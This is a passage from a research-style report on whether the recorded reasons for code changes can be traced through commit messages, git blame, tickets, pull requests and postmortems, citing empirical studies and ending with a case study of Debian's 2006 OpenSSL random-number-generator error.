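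The labelling and the choice of code also favoured a high count. Three people read each message, and when they could not agree on a sentence, it received every label any of them had chosen. Their agreement on rationale, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.60 overall and only 0.20 in the worst batch. They calculated these figures after meeting to settle disagreements. They had chosen the out-of-memory killer because they expected its messages to contain good reasons.

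Other parts of Linux have slightly lower rates. In *CoMRAT*, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2025) applied classifiers trained on their earlier labels to four more parts of the kernel. The share of commits with rationale ranged from 85% to 94% under the same broad definition.

Faragó and colleagues offer better evidence that Linux is different, because they judged its messages and other projects' by the same standard. Five experienced developers labelled 808 messages from 427 projects by whether each gave all the context a reader needs to understand what changed and why. One line could be enough for a simple change, and links did not count as context. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on 5,000 random messages from GitHub. Of these, 55% lacked context, compared with 3% for Linux.

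The classifier is imperfect, with an F1 of 83%, and may overrate long, formal messages, but errors of that size are unlikely to account for most of such a large gap. The gap more plausibly exists because the kernel community expects developers to explain why a patch is needed and how it affects the kernel. Someone looking for a reason in Linux can start with the commit message and often need nothing else, but stopping there in Retrofit would be a mistake.

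### Whether newer messages are better

Li and Ahmed used their classifier to track message quality over time and found that it fell overall, although developers believed their messages had improved. This is another reason to discount the 71% of developers who told Al Safwan and colleagues that they usually record their reasons.

The decline is not universal. In the out-of-memory killer's history, the proportion of sentences with rationale stayed near 60% throughout. The messages that Dhaouadi and colleagues single out for having no rationale all date from 2009 or earlier, and the researchers had the impression that quality improved over the years. Li and Ahmed analyzed only five projects, so their results can't support a general rule about old and new code either. To learn what to expect, a searcher can read a few dozen messages that the same team wrote around the time of the puzzling commit.

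An author may have had a reason for a change even if the commit message doesn't give one. In *Improving the Quality of Commit Messages in Students' Projects* (2023), about two thirds of the commits that students made from the command line didn't include a reason. When they used a modified application that asked for one, 76% of their messages described both what changed and why. The students could evidently explain their changes, but often didn't unless the software asked them to.

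### A reason for the commit, but not for the line

All the counts so far concern whole commits, but someone looking for a reason usually wants it for one line. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for an unusual kind of text, the instructions and tool descriptions that coding agents such as Codex and Gemini CLI add to what the user types before sending it to a language model. Developers revise this text in occasional bursts, and the researchers traced the revisions in four open-source agents to the pull requests and commits that introduced them.

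They found 440 pull requests and 56 commits that had no pull request. For each of these 496 changes, they searched the commit messages, any pull request and its review threads, and any linked tickets. They found a reason of some kind for 90% of the changes. Only 48% had a reason for revising the instructions themselves. For another 42%, they found a reason only for the larger change that included the revision, such as a new feature.

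A language model did most of this labelling. To check it, two of the researchers independently labelled a sample, and the model's agreement with the final human labels (kappa) was at least 0.82 in every category. That is higher than the agreement between the two people in Sun and colleagues' study, perhaps because deciding whether a reason concerns the instructions is easier than separating a Goal from a Need.

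The gap between 90% and 48% probably exists in ordinary code too. A pull request that adds a feature may touch 30 places in the code, and its description will explain the feature. If one of those places contains a strange check, the searcher will learn why the commit was made but not why the check is there. Sun and colleagues may have missed much of this effect because they removed tangled commits and labelled reasons for the change as a whole.

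Of the changes made without a pull request, 38% had no recorded reason, compared with 7% of those made through one. Developers may skip pull requests mainly for minor changes that need less explanation, so the use of pull requests may not explain the whole difference.

Some of the instructions govern permissions and operations that are hard to reverse. Paixão and colleagues found 24 changes to such instructions that came with a reason, and only two of those reasons mentioned safety. More often, developers wrote that they wanted to correct the model's behaviour. If developers explain changes to other safeguards the same way, searching a safeguard's history for words like "safety" or "security" will often miss the explanation.

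### A range for each source

The recording rate is the share of changes whose reason is written in a given source. The studies support rough ranges of this rate for the Need, but not a single recording rate.

Sun and colleagues' count for commit messages is 16%, or 9% to 27% allowing for sampling error. Tian and colleagues' second sample gives an estimate of 24%, which falls inside that range. A fair summary is 10% to 25%. Counting any reason given in words raises the figure to between 40% and 55%, which also fits the 45% of random GitHub messages that had enough context for Faragó and colleagues' classifier. *On the Use of Commit Messages for Corrective Software Maintenance* (Islam and Zacchiroli, 2026) gives no rate, but its review of 97 papers supports the conclusion that messages often lack the information needed to convey a change's intent.

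Tickets and pull requests take more working out, because Sun and colleagues do not report how many of each contained the Need. Their other totals set limits:

- The Need appeared in 49 records, of which ten were commit messages. At most five were code comments, since only five sentences in comments expressed a Need, and none were review threads. At least 34 must therefore have been tickets or pull requests.
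- Only 18 tickets had any rationale, so at least 16 of the pull requests contained the Need. No more than 28 can have done so, because pull requests had only 28 sentences that expressed it.
- By the same reasoning, between six and 18 of the tickets contained the Need.

| Source | Share of these records with the Need | Share of all changes with the Need in this source |
|---|---|---|
| Commit message | 10–25% | 10–25% |
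| Pull request | 33–57% | 15–45% |
| Ticket | 25–75% | 5–30% |
| Code-review thread | 0–20% | 0–5% |
| Code comments of all kinds | 2–4% | Up to 8% |
| All of these together | Not applicable | 40–65% |

The last column is lower for pull requests and tickets because many changes have neither, and some have more than one. The ranges for commit messages, review threads and all sources together allow for sampling error, but those for pull requests, tickets and comments do not and should be somewhat wider. None of these studies counted reasons in postmortems.

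The combined range is based mainly on the 34 commits out of 63. Paixão and colleagues found a similar share, 48%, although they studied other projects and used a different definition. Both figures come from active, popular public projects. Tian and colleagues picked projects where they expected to find some good messages, and less careful projects surely do worse. Tian and colleagues cite earlier research on more than 23,000 open-source projects, in which about 14% of commit messages were empty and another 66% had only a few words. Linux probably does much better than the table suggests.

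In an ordinary project, someone who opened all these records would still find no Need for roughly 35% to 60% of changes. This is a best case, because Sun and colleagues had already found the linked records and discarded 48 unrelated ones.

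## Whether the trail leads to the right record

Sun and colleagues had already collected the records, but someone who starts from one odd line of code has to find them first. That means tracing the line to the commit that put it there, then tracing that commit to the discussion behind it. In tests on Java code, the best tools now find more than 90% of the commits that changed a given piece of code. The second step depends on a developer having linked the commit to the discussion, and that link is missing for somewhere between a quarter and a half of bug fixes.

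### How blame assigns lines to commits

Git stores each commit as a snapshot of the whole project, so it has no list of who wrote which line. Blame works this out on request. It first assigns every line of a file to the newest commit, then compares that version with the one before it. It reassigns any line that also appears in the older version to the older commit and leaves the rest where they are. Git repeats the comparison, one version at a time, until it has traced every line to a commit.

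Blame therefore returns the latest commit whose predecessor did not contain the line in exactly that form. Often this commit introduced the line, but it may only have added a space to it. *Why Git blame sucks for understanding WTF code*, a guide for programmers, notes that blame also treats a line as a unit, even if the reader cares about only part of it, and considers only one file.

Identical lines also cause errors, because a comparison can match a line with a copy elsewhere in the file. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) tested a tracker built on reverse blame, which starts from an old version and follows its lines forwards. The tracker missed 34 of the 133 lines that had changed. Of those 34, 24 had an identical line elsewhere in the file, compared with 19 of the 99 it found. Guard clauses, short checks that leave a function early, often contain repeated lines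 such as `return null;`, so they are probably at more risk than most code. Tracking a line by its number was much worse, and only 36% of the changes it reported were real. An agent that finds "line 233" in an old review should search for the text of that line, not its number.

### A guard clause through four changes

Suppose an online shop has a function `chargeCard` in `billing.js`. A developer named Ana adds a guard clause at the top: `if (order.total === 0) return;`. Her commit message explains that the bank counts a charge of zero as a failed attempt and blocks the card after three. Running plain blame on the guard returns Ana's commit, so no further search is needed.

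A year later, Ben runs a formatting program that replaces the tabs in the file with spaces. Blame now returns Ben's commit for every indented line. The option `-w` ignores differences in whitespace, so blame returns Ana's commit again. The option `--ignore-rev` does the same by skipping a commit that the searcher names. Many projects list such commits in a file so that nobody has to find them again. If a skipped commit changed the words of a line as well as its spacing, Git guesses which older line it came from.

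Then Chloe moves the whole function to `payments.js`, and blame returns her commit. The searcher now needs `-C`, because `-M` follows only lines moved within one file, while `-C` also looks in other files that the same commit changed. Without `-w` as well, blame would stop at Ben's commit. By default, `-C` ignores copied blocks with fewer than 40 letters and digits. The function is long enough, but the guard has only 19, so `-C` would have missed it if Chloe had moved it alone.

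Chloe did this on a branch with eleven other commits, one of which changed the guard to `order.total <= 0` with the message "Refunds have negative totals". When the team accepted her pull request, GitHub squashed the twelve commits into one, called "Rework payments (#530)". Blame now returns this commit for the guard, with or without the options. `-C` can still trace the rest of the function to the old file, but not the guard, because its text has changed and blame matches only unchanged lines.

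| Latest change | Commit that plain blame returns | How to reach Ana's commit |
|---|---|---|
| Ana adds the guard | Ana's fix, with the reason | Nothing more to do |
| Ben reformats the file | "Run formatter" | `-w`, or `--ignore-rev` with Ben's commit |
| Chloe moves the function | "Move chargeCard" | `-w` and `-C` together |
| The team squashes Chloe's branch | "Rework payments (#530)" | Blame `billing.js` as it was before the squash, with `-w` |

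The last remedy works only if the searcher realises that the function came from `billing.js`, which the squashed commit's diff would show. The message about refunds is no longer in the main history, but the page for pull request 530 normally still lists the twelve original commits.

### Searching by text or by function

`git log -S`, which found the origin of the lock in Bitcoin Core, would do better here than blame. It lists commits that changed how many times a piece of text occurs in a file. A search for `order.total` would return Ana's commit and the squashed one. It would skip Ben's, which changed only the spaces around the text, and it also skips commits that move text within a file, because neither kind of change alters the count. The `-G` option lists every commit whose added or removed lines match a pattern, so it would include Ben's, and `--grep` searches commit messages. All three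 need distinctive text, because a search for `return null` could produce hundreds of commits.

`git log -L` takes a function's name or a range of lines and lists the commits that changed that code. This is useful for seeing a function's full history, but the trace usually ends at the commit that moved the function in from another file.

These commands can't find history that is missing from the copy. Automated systems often save time by making a shallow copy of a project, which contains only the newest commit or the last few. Blame then assigns all older lines to the oldest commit available, whose author may never have touched those lines. Git marks that commit with a caret, and `git fetch --unshallow` downloads the rest of the history. An agent should check whether the copy is shallow before drawing conclusions from its history.

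An imported repository is harder to repair. If a team switched to Git by copying in its current files, `git blame` will end at a commit with a message like "Initial import", and any older history is in another system or lost. The Linux kernel's main Git history begins this way in April 2005.

### How often lines move, change or disappear into a squash

The invented guard's eventful history is not very unusual. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) followed 32.5 million new lines through the histories of 120 TypeScript projects and found that 19.9% were rewritten versions of earlier lines, which blame would treat as new. Another 1.8 million lines moved to a different file. Together, these are about 24% of the lines that plain blame would count as new. The true share is higher, since Gurov did not record lines that moved within a file.

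The whitespace option helps with few of these. In one of Gurov's samples, the first change to 17% of lines was to their wording, and the first change to only 2.6% was to formatting alone. Moves are easier to spot because they come in bulk. Two thirds of them occur in the 0.6% of commits that each move a hundred lines or more. If blame returns a commit that size, the searcher should assume the line is older than the commit.

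A commit that refactors code, changing its structure but not its behaviour, sometimes hides an earlier refactoring commit. *Refactoring Graphs* (Brito, Hora and Valente, 2020) reports that in ten Java projects, 12.9% of groups of connected method moves, renames and extractions spanned two or more commits.

Squashing is common and becoming more so. *The Ground Is Shifting* (Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu, 2026) found GitHub's standard title for squashed pull requests in 39% of 341,397 public projects with more than 1,000 commits each. The share of projects using it rose from 18% in 2016 to 39% in 2025. These are undercounts, since a project can change the format of the title. In eight well-known projects that squash at least some pull requests, between 35% and 65% of accepted pull requests had more than one commit, and the average was between two and seven commits.

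Squashing also has an advantage for someone looking for the reason behind a change. The standard title of a squashed commit ends with the pull request number, so the searcher loses the separate commit messages but gains a link to the discussion. Bock and colleagues counted the original commits through GitHub in May 2026, so GitHub, at least, still had a record of them, but an agent's local copy of the repository usually doesn't. Squashing and rebasing, another way of rewriting history, also give commits new identifiers, so a search for the new identifier may miss a ticket that cites the old one.

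In *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection*, Chen and Hayashi (2026) squashed neighbouring commits in 32 Java projects and reran a program that detects refactorings. For every 100 refactorings in the original history, the program could no longer find about ten, for instance because one commit had created a variable and the next had removed it. But it also found about six new ones. In the library mbassador, a developer had copied a class to a new file in one commit and deleted the original in the next, so the program could detect the move only after the commits were combined. To follow such a copy, blame needs `-C` twice, because a single `-C` ignores files that the commit left unchanged.

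### Tests against hand-checked histories

Researchers have built tools that parse code instead of comparing lines of text, and have tested them against histories that people checked by hand. They report precision, the share of the commits a tool returns that belong to the history, and recall, the share of the commits in the history that the tool returns.

*Refactoring-aware Block Tracking in Commit History* (Hasan, Tsantalis and Alikhanifard, 2024) tested a tool, CodeTracker, on 1,280 blocks of code from 20 Java projects. `if` statements, the form most guard clauses take, made up 929 of the blocks. CodeTracker goes back one commit at a time, looking for the method that contains the block. It looks first for the method unchanged, then with a different body, then with a different name or parameters, and finally in other files. It then matches each statement in the method to its earlier version,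 so it can follow a block even when a variable is renamed or a `for` loop becomes a `while` loop.

CodeTracker found the commits that changed a block with 99.8% precision and recall, or 99.5% for both when it also had to identify the kind of change. The main baseline used the same procedure but matched statements with a different program, GumTree. The other baseline was Git's own `git log -L`, which tended to lose track of a block when developers reordered the methods in a file or restructured the code around the block. It also failed when somebody reformatted a whole file. In those cases the researchers restarted it with line ranges they set by hand, so its score is higher than it would have been without that help.

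| Test | Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 blocks (Hasan and colleagues) | CodeTracker | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| | GumTree-based baseline | 94.6% | 83.6% |
| | `git log -L` by line range | 73.7% | 83.5% |
| 200 new methods (Islam and colleagues) | HistoryFinder | 96.4% | 98.3% |
| | CodeTracker | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| | CodeShovel | 93.4% | 84.2% |
| | `git log -L` by line range | 49.0% | 76.7% |
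| | `git log -L` by function name | 41.3% | 69.0% |

CodeTracker's near-perfect score is less reliable because one of the researchers built the correct histories by confirming or correcting each step of CodeTracker's own output. A plausible mistake could easily survive that check. The researchers also relied on an earlier set of histories for the 200 methods that contained the blocks, and that set had errors.

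Islam, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *HistoryFinder*, found those errors through a more laborious process. For each method, they pooled the commits that five different tools returned, and two experienced engineers checked every commit and added any that all the tools had missed. Not counting changes to comments, annotations and formatting, they changed 43 of the 200 histories in the version that CodeTracker's developers had used, adding 134 commits and removing 67. In the project Checkstyle, for example, the history of a method called `fireErrors` began too late because the method had once been called `displayErrors`, so anyone relying on that history would have stopped at the wrong commit. CodeTracker's developers have since corrected the history.

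The researchers then built histories for 200 methods from 20 other projects, and the lower half of the table shows the results. Building both sets of histories took each engineer about 300 hours. CodeTracker's 93% recall on these methods is probably a better guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar code than the 99.8%, although following a method is a slightly different task from following a block. Git's own search returned about as many wrong commits as right ones.

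Neither test reports how often a tool reached the first commit, which is usually the one that matters to somebody looking for a reason. A single wrong match early in the trace can lose all the older history. One of CodeTracker's few errors involved the kind of code in question here. Two `if` statements contained the same line, `return d;`, and the tool followed the wrong one. Both tools work only on Java, and Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that CodeTracker offers no particular help in explaining why a block exists.

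### Finding the commit that introduced a bug

Researchers have spent longer studying a related problem, which is how to start from a commit that fixes a bug and find the earlier commit that introduced it. The standard method, SZZ, dates from 2005 and is named after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It runs blame on the lines that the fix deleted or changed, and treats the commits that blame returns as suspects. Linux is good for testing it because its developers often name the faulty commit in the message of the fix. The researchers hide that part of the message from the tools.

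*AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 1,500 Linux fixes, SZZ found 58% of the commits that had introduced the bugs, and only 45% of the commits it returned were right. A method based on blame could not have avoided many of these failures. In 17.5% of the fixes, the developer had only added lines, so there were no old lines to trace. In another 14%, the bug had started outside the history of the files the fix changed.

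Lyu and colleagues' own system, AgentSZZ, gives a language model five Git commands, including blame and searches by text and function, and up to 15 turns to use them. It found 71% of the faulty commits, with a precision of 79%. In one case, the fix was in a storage device driver, and blame led to a commit that had only replaced indirect calls with direct ones. The agent identified this as a refactoring, searched for the function's previous name, and found a 2017 commit that had rewritten event handling in a different file.

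Lyu and colleagues examined 50 errors made by AgentSZZ. In 35 of them, the agent picked a related commit, often a later one, instead of the earliest commit that introduced the fault. It expressed high confidence in 40 of the 50. A searcher can therefore land on the wrong commit without noticing, since a related commit often has a believable explanation of its own.

Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, did better with a simpler system, which collected the history of every file the fix touched and let an agent search it. On 100 Linux fixes made after the main model's training cutoff, SZZ had an F1 of 0.56, while the agents scored between 0.74 and 0.86 depending on the model and software. The agents searched the history for short pieces of text from the fix or its message, typically about 21 characters long, instead of reading all of it. One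 fix only added a check to a function, so SZZ had no deleted or modified lines to trace, but the agent searched for the function's name and found the commit that had created it.

The same approach was less successful on Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation, where its F1 was 0.65, compared with 0.48 for SZZ. Of 13 failures on the Linux fixes, four happened because the faulty commit had changed other files, and in three the developers' own label was doubtful. Linux's unusually informative commit messages may also have raised the scores. The F1 of an earlier version of the system fell from 0.81 to 0.73 without the commit message.

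### Where a bug began and where a purpose began

These figures do not directly measure how often a searcher will find the reason for a line. In the shop example, the bug came from the commit that first created `chargeCard` without a check for empty orders. A search for the bug's origin starts at Ana's fix and goes backwards, but someone who wants to know why the guard exists should stop at Ana's fix, because the guard's purpose comes from that commit.

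Searching for a line's purpose is easier in some ways. The line still exists, so the searcher has its exact text. Fixes that only add lines are the worst case for SZZ, but running blame on the added lines leads straight to the fix, provided nobody has changed those lines since.

But code can gain new purposes over time. Ana wanted the guard to stop the bank blocking cards, and Chloe later extended it to refunds. Anybody who wants to delete the guard needs to know both reasons, and will miss one by reading only the first commit or only the latest.

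A line can also acquire a purpose without changing. If a developer later adds free samples to the shop, relying on the guard to keep them from reaching the bank, no history of the guard will include that commit. AgentSZZ's instructions rule out commits that merely exposed an existing bug, which makes sense for finding where a fault began. But when the question is why a line is needed, the most important commit may be one elsewhere that made it necessary. To find that commit, the searcher has to look at the code that uses the function as well as the history of the line. None of these studies tested that kind of search.

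### From the commit to the ticket

The right commit may not lead to a ticket. Across the six projects in *Traceability in the Wild* (2018), about 48% of commits linked to no ticket. The share was 15% in the database Derby and 76% in the build tool Maven. Many of these commits probably never had a ticket, so the share with missing links is probably lower. In the same study, 1,272 of Derby's 2,638 bug tickets had no commit attached, although some of those tickets presumably never led to a fix.

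Bug fixes are a better test, since somebody has usually reported the problem. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research by Bachmann and colleagues which found that up to 52.4% of bug-fixing commits lack a link. Aranda and Venolia's survey at Microsoft gave a lower figure of 23%.

*Fair and Balanced?* (Bird et al., 2009) found that whether a fix was linked to a bug report varied with the severity of the bug and the experience of the people involved. A searcher who judges a project's fixes by the linked ones may therefore get a distorted picture of the rest.

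Automatic searches also miss links that exist. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) compared the usual automatic search with a partly manual one that identified 18,721 correct links between commits and bug tickets. The automatic search found a median of 85.4% of a project's links. One of its checks required the commit's author to be the person assigned to the ticket, which was not always the case. Some ticket data no longer exists, and the researchers estimate that about 4% of the commits for which they found no link may be bug fixes whose ticket data was lost.

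A number in a commit message can also mislead, because GitHub numbers tickets and pull requests in a single series and "#1234" could be either. In *Locating Bug IDs and Development Logs in Open Source Software Projects (OSS)*, Romo, Capiluppi and Ali found more than 2,000 commit messages in the code editor Brackets whose number belonged to a pull request. This matters little to a person who opens the page, but a program that looks only for tickets would discard the pull request, which is the most useful record.

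Without a ticket number, the searcher can look for a ticket with similar wording, which is riskier. *Back to the Basics* (2025) gives the example of a ticket to upgrade a component called nb-javac to version 11. The commit that shares the most words with the ticket updates nb-javac for JDK 12, and the real fix shares fewer. An agent could avoid picking the wrong commit by comparing version numbers and dates.

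Sometimes the ticket leads only to another ticket. In the trackers that *Beyond Duplicates* (2022) examined, an average of 35% of tickets were linked to another, and some of those links pointed to private tickets that outsiders cannot open. Private tickets often concern security or a particular customer, so some of the strongest reasons for odd code may be recorded in them.

Xiao and colleagues report that 70% of the distinct links in commit messages suffer from decay, compared with the 14% of changeable pages that no longer worked. The figure for links is probably so much higher because one retired site can account for a huge number of different links. If a dead link includes a ticket number, the searcher can try that number in the project's current tracker, but a team that has changed trackers may have renumbered its tickets.

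### The wrong ticket, the wrong label and the wrong part of a commit

A working link may still lead to a discussion of something else. Sun and colleagues checked 114 automatically collected tickets and pull requests for relevance and found that 41 (36%) mainly concerned another change. They also discarded seven review threads, evidently from the rejected pull requests. These 48 records were only 14% of the 339 they had collected, but the 339 included commit messages and code comments, which they took straight from the commits and did not check for relevance.

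This happens because a link shows only that somebody mentioned the commit. Someone may cite it in a later pull request as the source of a new problem, or list it in a ticket among several changes. A person can usually tell whether a discussion explains the commit by reading it alongside the diff, and the two researchers who did this agreed almost perfectly by the end (kappa 0.93). An agent that summarizes every linked discussion would give the wrong reason alongside the right one, or instead of it.

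Tickets can also have the wrong label. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, read more than 7,000 tickets from five open-source projects and found that 33.8% of those labelled as bugs were about something else, such as a new feature, documentation or a refactoring. A "bug" label therefore doesn't prove that a line of code prevents a failure, and the ticket's description is a safer guide for somebody deciding whether to delete the line.

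Even a correct ticket may not apply to the line in question. A tangled commit serves several purposes, and the ticket may explain only one of them. Herbold and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, had many people label individual lines in bug fixes from Java projects. Only 17% to 32% of the changed lines fixed the bug. Most of the rest were tests, documentation and similar material. In the files that make up the working program, the share was 66% to 87%.

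When a bug fix changed an odd line in the program itself, the ticket behind the fix is relevant to that line in roughly two thirds to seven eighths of cases. The remaining lines may be clean-ups that the developer made in passing. Squashing makes this worse because it can combine twelve tidy commits into one tangled commit. Some researchers have tried to split tangled commits automatically for agents, but a searcher can do a simple version by hand by checking whether the problem in the ticket would return without the line.

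### How many searches arrive

No study has traced a random sample of odd lines to the recorded reasons for them. An estimate therefore has to combine results for the separate steps and assume that somebody wrote the reason down.

If the reason is in the commit message, the searcher only has to find the right commit. Plain blame should find it for about 75% of lines, since about 24% of the lines it reports as new have an earlier history. A patient searcher who also uses blame's options, text searches and a good tracing tool, where one exists, will probably find it for 80% to 95%. The lower figure is close to the agents' scores on Linux bugs, and the upper figure is close to the Java tools' results.

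If the reason is in a ticket or pull request, the searcher also needs a link to it. Between 48% and 77% of bug fixes have one. The lower number is based on Bachmann and colleagues' highest figure for missing links, and the higher one on the Microsoft survey. Multiplying both by the 75% for plain blame gives roughly 35% to 60%. A patient searcher may also find links that a standard search misses. If these are as common as in *Problems with SZZ and Features*, between 56% and 90% of fixes have a usable link, and the overall range rises to between 45% and 85%.

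| Where somebody wrote the reason | Plain blame and the obvious link | Patient search |
|---|---|---|
| Commit message | About 75% | 80–95% |
| Ticket or pull request | 35–60% | 45–85% |

The figures for links are the weakest because they cover only bug fixes and come mostly from older projects with a separate ticket tracker. On GitHub, where squashed commits normally include the pull request number, the true share is probably near the top of the range or above it. The figure for plain blame is also weak, because it describes ordinary lines in TypeScript projects, and odd lines may be older and have moved more often. It also counts every rewritten line as a failure, although the commit that rewrote a line sometimes repeats the reason for it.

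Multiplying the steps' probabilities assumes that the steps fail independently, which is doubtful. A team that squashes commits carelessly may also forget to link its tickets, so failed searches would be concentrated in certain projects. The estimate also leaves out searchers who misread the right ticket or accept one of the 36% of linked discussions that concern another change.

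## Postmortems and documented cases of lost reasons

Those estimates leave out postmortems, even though a postmortem is probably the record most likely to describe the harm a piece of code prevents. This is because the people who write it have usually just seen that harm happen.

According to *Software Engineering at Google* (2017), the people involved in a significant outage or similar mishap at the company have to write down the impact, a timeline, the root cause or causes, what worked and what didn't, and the actions that would make a repeat less likely. They try to quantify the impact, such as how long the outage lasted, how many queries failed and how much revenue the company lost. Anyone deciding whether to keep a safeguard can use these figures directly.

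### From the outage to the line of code

A postmortem's list of actions connects it to the code. Google prefers its teams to file each action as a bug and assign it to a particular person. If that person cites the bug's number in the commit message, a searcher can trace an odd line of code back to the postmortem. Without the number, the searcher may never learn that there was an outage.

The tickets for these actions are worth reading along with the postmortem, because they may explain particular lines better than it does. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) examined the comments, including those from code review, on a random sample of 40 such follow-up tasks. Some developers were still investigating how the system had behaved, although the official analysis was over. Others tried to reproduce the failure, assessed the risk of a repeat, or compared possible fixes by asking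 how each would have affected the incident. These comparisons include the Alternatives, which developers seldom record elsewhere.

Most safeguards have no postmortem. Google requires one only for serious failures, so a check added after a minor bug, or after a reviewer spotted a danger, would not require one. A working safeguard also prevents the outage that might have led someone to write about it. The lack of a postmortem is therefore very weak evidence that a piece of code is unnecessary.

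### How complete postmortems are

For *Failures and Fixes* (2020), researchers collected ten lists of public incident reports and read the reports in random order until they had 15 detailed enough to study. They had to go through 584. Most gave the cause of the failure and how engineers had stopped it, often because the company wanted to reassure its users, but left out how engineers had detected and investigated the problem.

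That is about one usable report in 39, but the figure is less discouraging for someone who wants to know why a safeguard exists, because most of the reports included the cause. The stated causes may not go deep enough, though. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) describes a sample of 377 reports from public databases in aviation, rail, energy, the car industry and other fields. The researchers judged the root-cause analyses to be poor because they were too shallow, a proper analysis was not feasible, or outsiders could not access them. An analysis that outsiders can't read may still be good, and the findings suggest that closed databases contain more informative reports than open ones. An agent with access to a company's internal postmortems may therefore do better than these studies imply.

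Root-cause labels need more caution than the text of a report. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of research on how teams sort bugs and incidents, notes that teams' initial assignments are often inaccurate and need repeated reassessment. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models diagnose cloud outages, using public reports that people other than the original owners labelled. The researchers acknowledge that some of these labels may reflect the labellers' own interpretation, and that incomplete reports are normal in this field.

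Hindsight also affects what people write. During one outage described in *Learning From Lessons Learned* (2024), several engineers reviewed the configuration changes that had triggered it, and everyone "dismissed them as irrelevant". A reader of the finished postmortem knows that those changes mattered, so the engineers' judgement looks worse than it was. The same study found that teams drew lessons not only from the original trigger but also from how a failure spread, what responders did and how automated systems behaved. A strange piece of code may therefore date from an outage whose official root cause was unrelated to that code.

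Unlike averages, individual cases can show how a reason gets lost and what happens next. But they can't show how often removing code does harm, because a programmer who deletes useless code and breaks nothing has no reason to publish an account of it. Measuring how often odd code is needed requires samples of ordinary code. The three cases that follow became well known because something went badly wrong or because people suspected that it had.

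### Two identical lines in Debian's OpenSSL

Debian is a free operating system whose volunteers package other people's software, sometimes after modifying it. One package is OpenSSL, an encryption library that many programs use. OpenSSL makes its keys with a random number generator, which mixes unpredictable data into a pool and draws numbers from it. Anyone who can guess what went into the pool can guess the keys.

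On 19 April 2006, Richard Kettlewell opened the Debian ticket *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006). Valgrind watches a program run and warns when it uses memory that hasn't been filled with data. This is normally a bug, and OpenSSL's random number generator was causing such warnings. Kurt Roeckx, who maintained the package, traced them to two places in one file where the same instruction appeared. That instruction, `MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`, mixes the contents of the memory called `buf` into the generator's calculations.

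Roeckx asked OpenSSL's developers about removing both lines. The message, quoted in *The perils of security tools* (Klimov, 2008), showed the code and gave the line numbers. Roeckx could see only one effect, that the pool might receive less unpredictable data, but wrote, "I have no idea what effect this really has on the RNG." According to Andres P (2010), the OpenSSL developer Ulf Möller replied on 1 May 2006 in favour of removing the lines to stop Valgrind's warnings. The ticket was closed as fixed in Debian's tracker two weeks later.

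The two lines looked the same but did different jobs, as Hudson (2008), in *The actual change*, explained after the fault became public:

| | Line 247 | Line 467 |
|---|---|---|
| Job of the surrounding function | Adds unpredictable data to the pool | Supplies random numbers to a program |
| Contents of `buf` | Data that the program provides for the pool | Whatever is already in the memory that will receive the numbers |
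| Marking in the code | None | A switch called `PURIFY` and the comment "purify complains" |
| Effect of removing the line | The pool loses most of its sources | Slight, according to Hudson |

Line 467 used leftover memory as a minor extra input. Line 247 was essential because without it, its function accepted data from programs but ignored it. A contributor to Financial Cryptography (2008) pointed out that Kettlewell's ticket had concerned only the marked line and Roeckx had extended the fix to the other.

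Debian announced the consequences on 13 May 2008. Weimer (2008), in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, credits Luciano Bello with the discovery. Mondoo's copy of the advisory recommends that users recreate every key they had made with the affected versions. It also warns that importing a weak key could put other systems at risk. So few keys were possible that a tool for detecting them used a table of about 250,000 entries, which an attacker could try one by one.

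The reason for the warnings had been on record since May 2003, when Crispin F. (2003) wrote to Valgrind's mailing list that they were a known problem in OpenSSL. The message explained that the library used uninitialized memory to generate random numbers, and it told readers to search the file for the word PURIFY. The explanation was correct, but it was in another project's archive and described only line 467. Roeckx's message suggests that the maintainer had already worked out this much. Finding the 2003 message might have made the mistake more likely, by confirming that the instruction only mixed in leftover data.

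Nobody seems to have explained, at least in these discussions, what line 247 was for. The people who wrote it must have thought that a line that adds data, in a function for adding data, was too obvious to need a comment. The surrounding code was therefore a better guide to its purpose than the project's correspondence. A test that fed the generator different data and checked whether its internal state changed would also have exposed the problem.

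The difference was hard to see in the diff, which shows only a few lines on either side of each change. Hudson thought this had helped the error get past OpenSSL's developers. Hudson also missed it when first reading the patch, even after the announcement, and understood only after looking at the whole file.

Young (2008), who originally wrote the code, took part of the blame in *The perils of security tools*, writing that the comment "purify complains" had not made clear why the complaint didn't matter. (Purify is an older tool that gives the same kind of warning.) Young also wondered why a reviewer would not conclude from the comment that the author knew about the warning and had kept the line for a reason.

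This is generally sensible, but here it would have protected the wrong line. The comment was on line 467, which Debian could do without, while the vital line, 247, had none. The `PURIFY` switch was a better clue. Whoever added it had applied it to only one of the two identical instructions, so they presumably wanted the other to run in every version of the program. The switch was also a safer way to quieten Valgrind. In *Syscall param write(buf) points to uninitialised byte(s)*, a message to users of the download tool curl, Stenberg (2007) suggested rebuilding OpenSSL with `PURIFY` turned on, which would have removed line 467 and kept line 247.

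Even the insiders disagreed about where the switch came from. Hudson attributed it to the OpenSSL project, while Young, after checking again, placed the code in SSLeay, the earlier library from which OpenSSL developed. If Young was right, a search of OpenSSL's history alone would not have found the original commit.

Roeckx, the maintainer, had been careful enough to find the lines, admit not understanding them, and ask the people most likely to know. Klimov guessed that nobody at OpenSSL had bothered to check exactly which code the question was about. The reply also came from Möller, who had less authority than it may have seemed. *Security Flaws in Free Software* (2008) first described Möller as a core developer, then corrected this to an ordinary team member. An answer from a project's developers is reliable only if they have read the code properly, so the person asking needs to find out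 whether they have looked at both lines in context.

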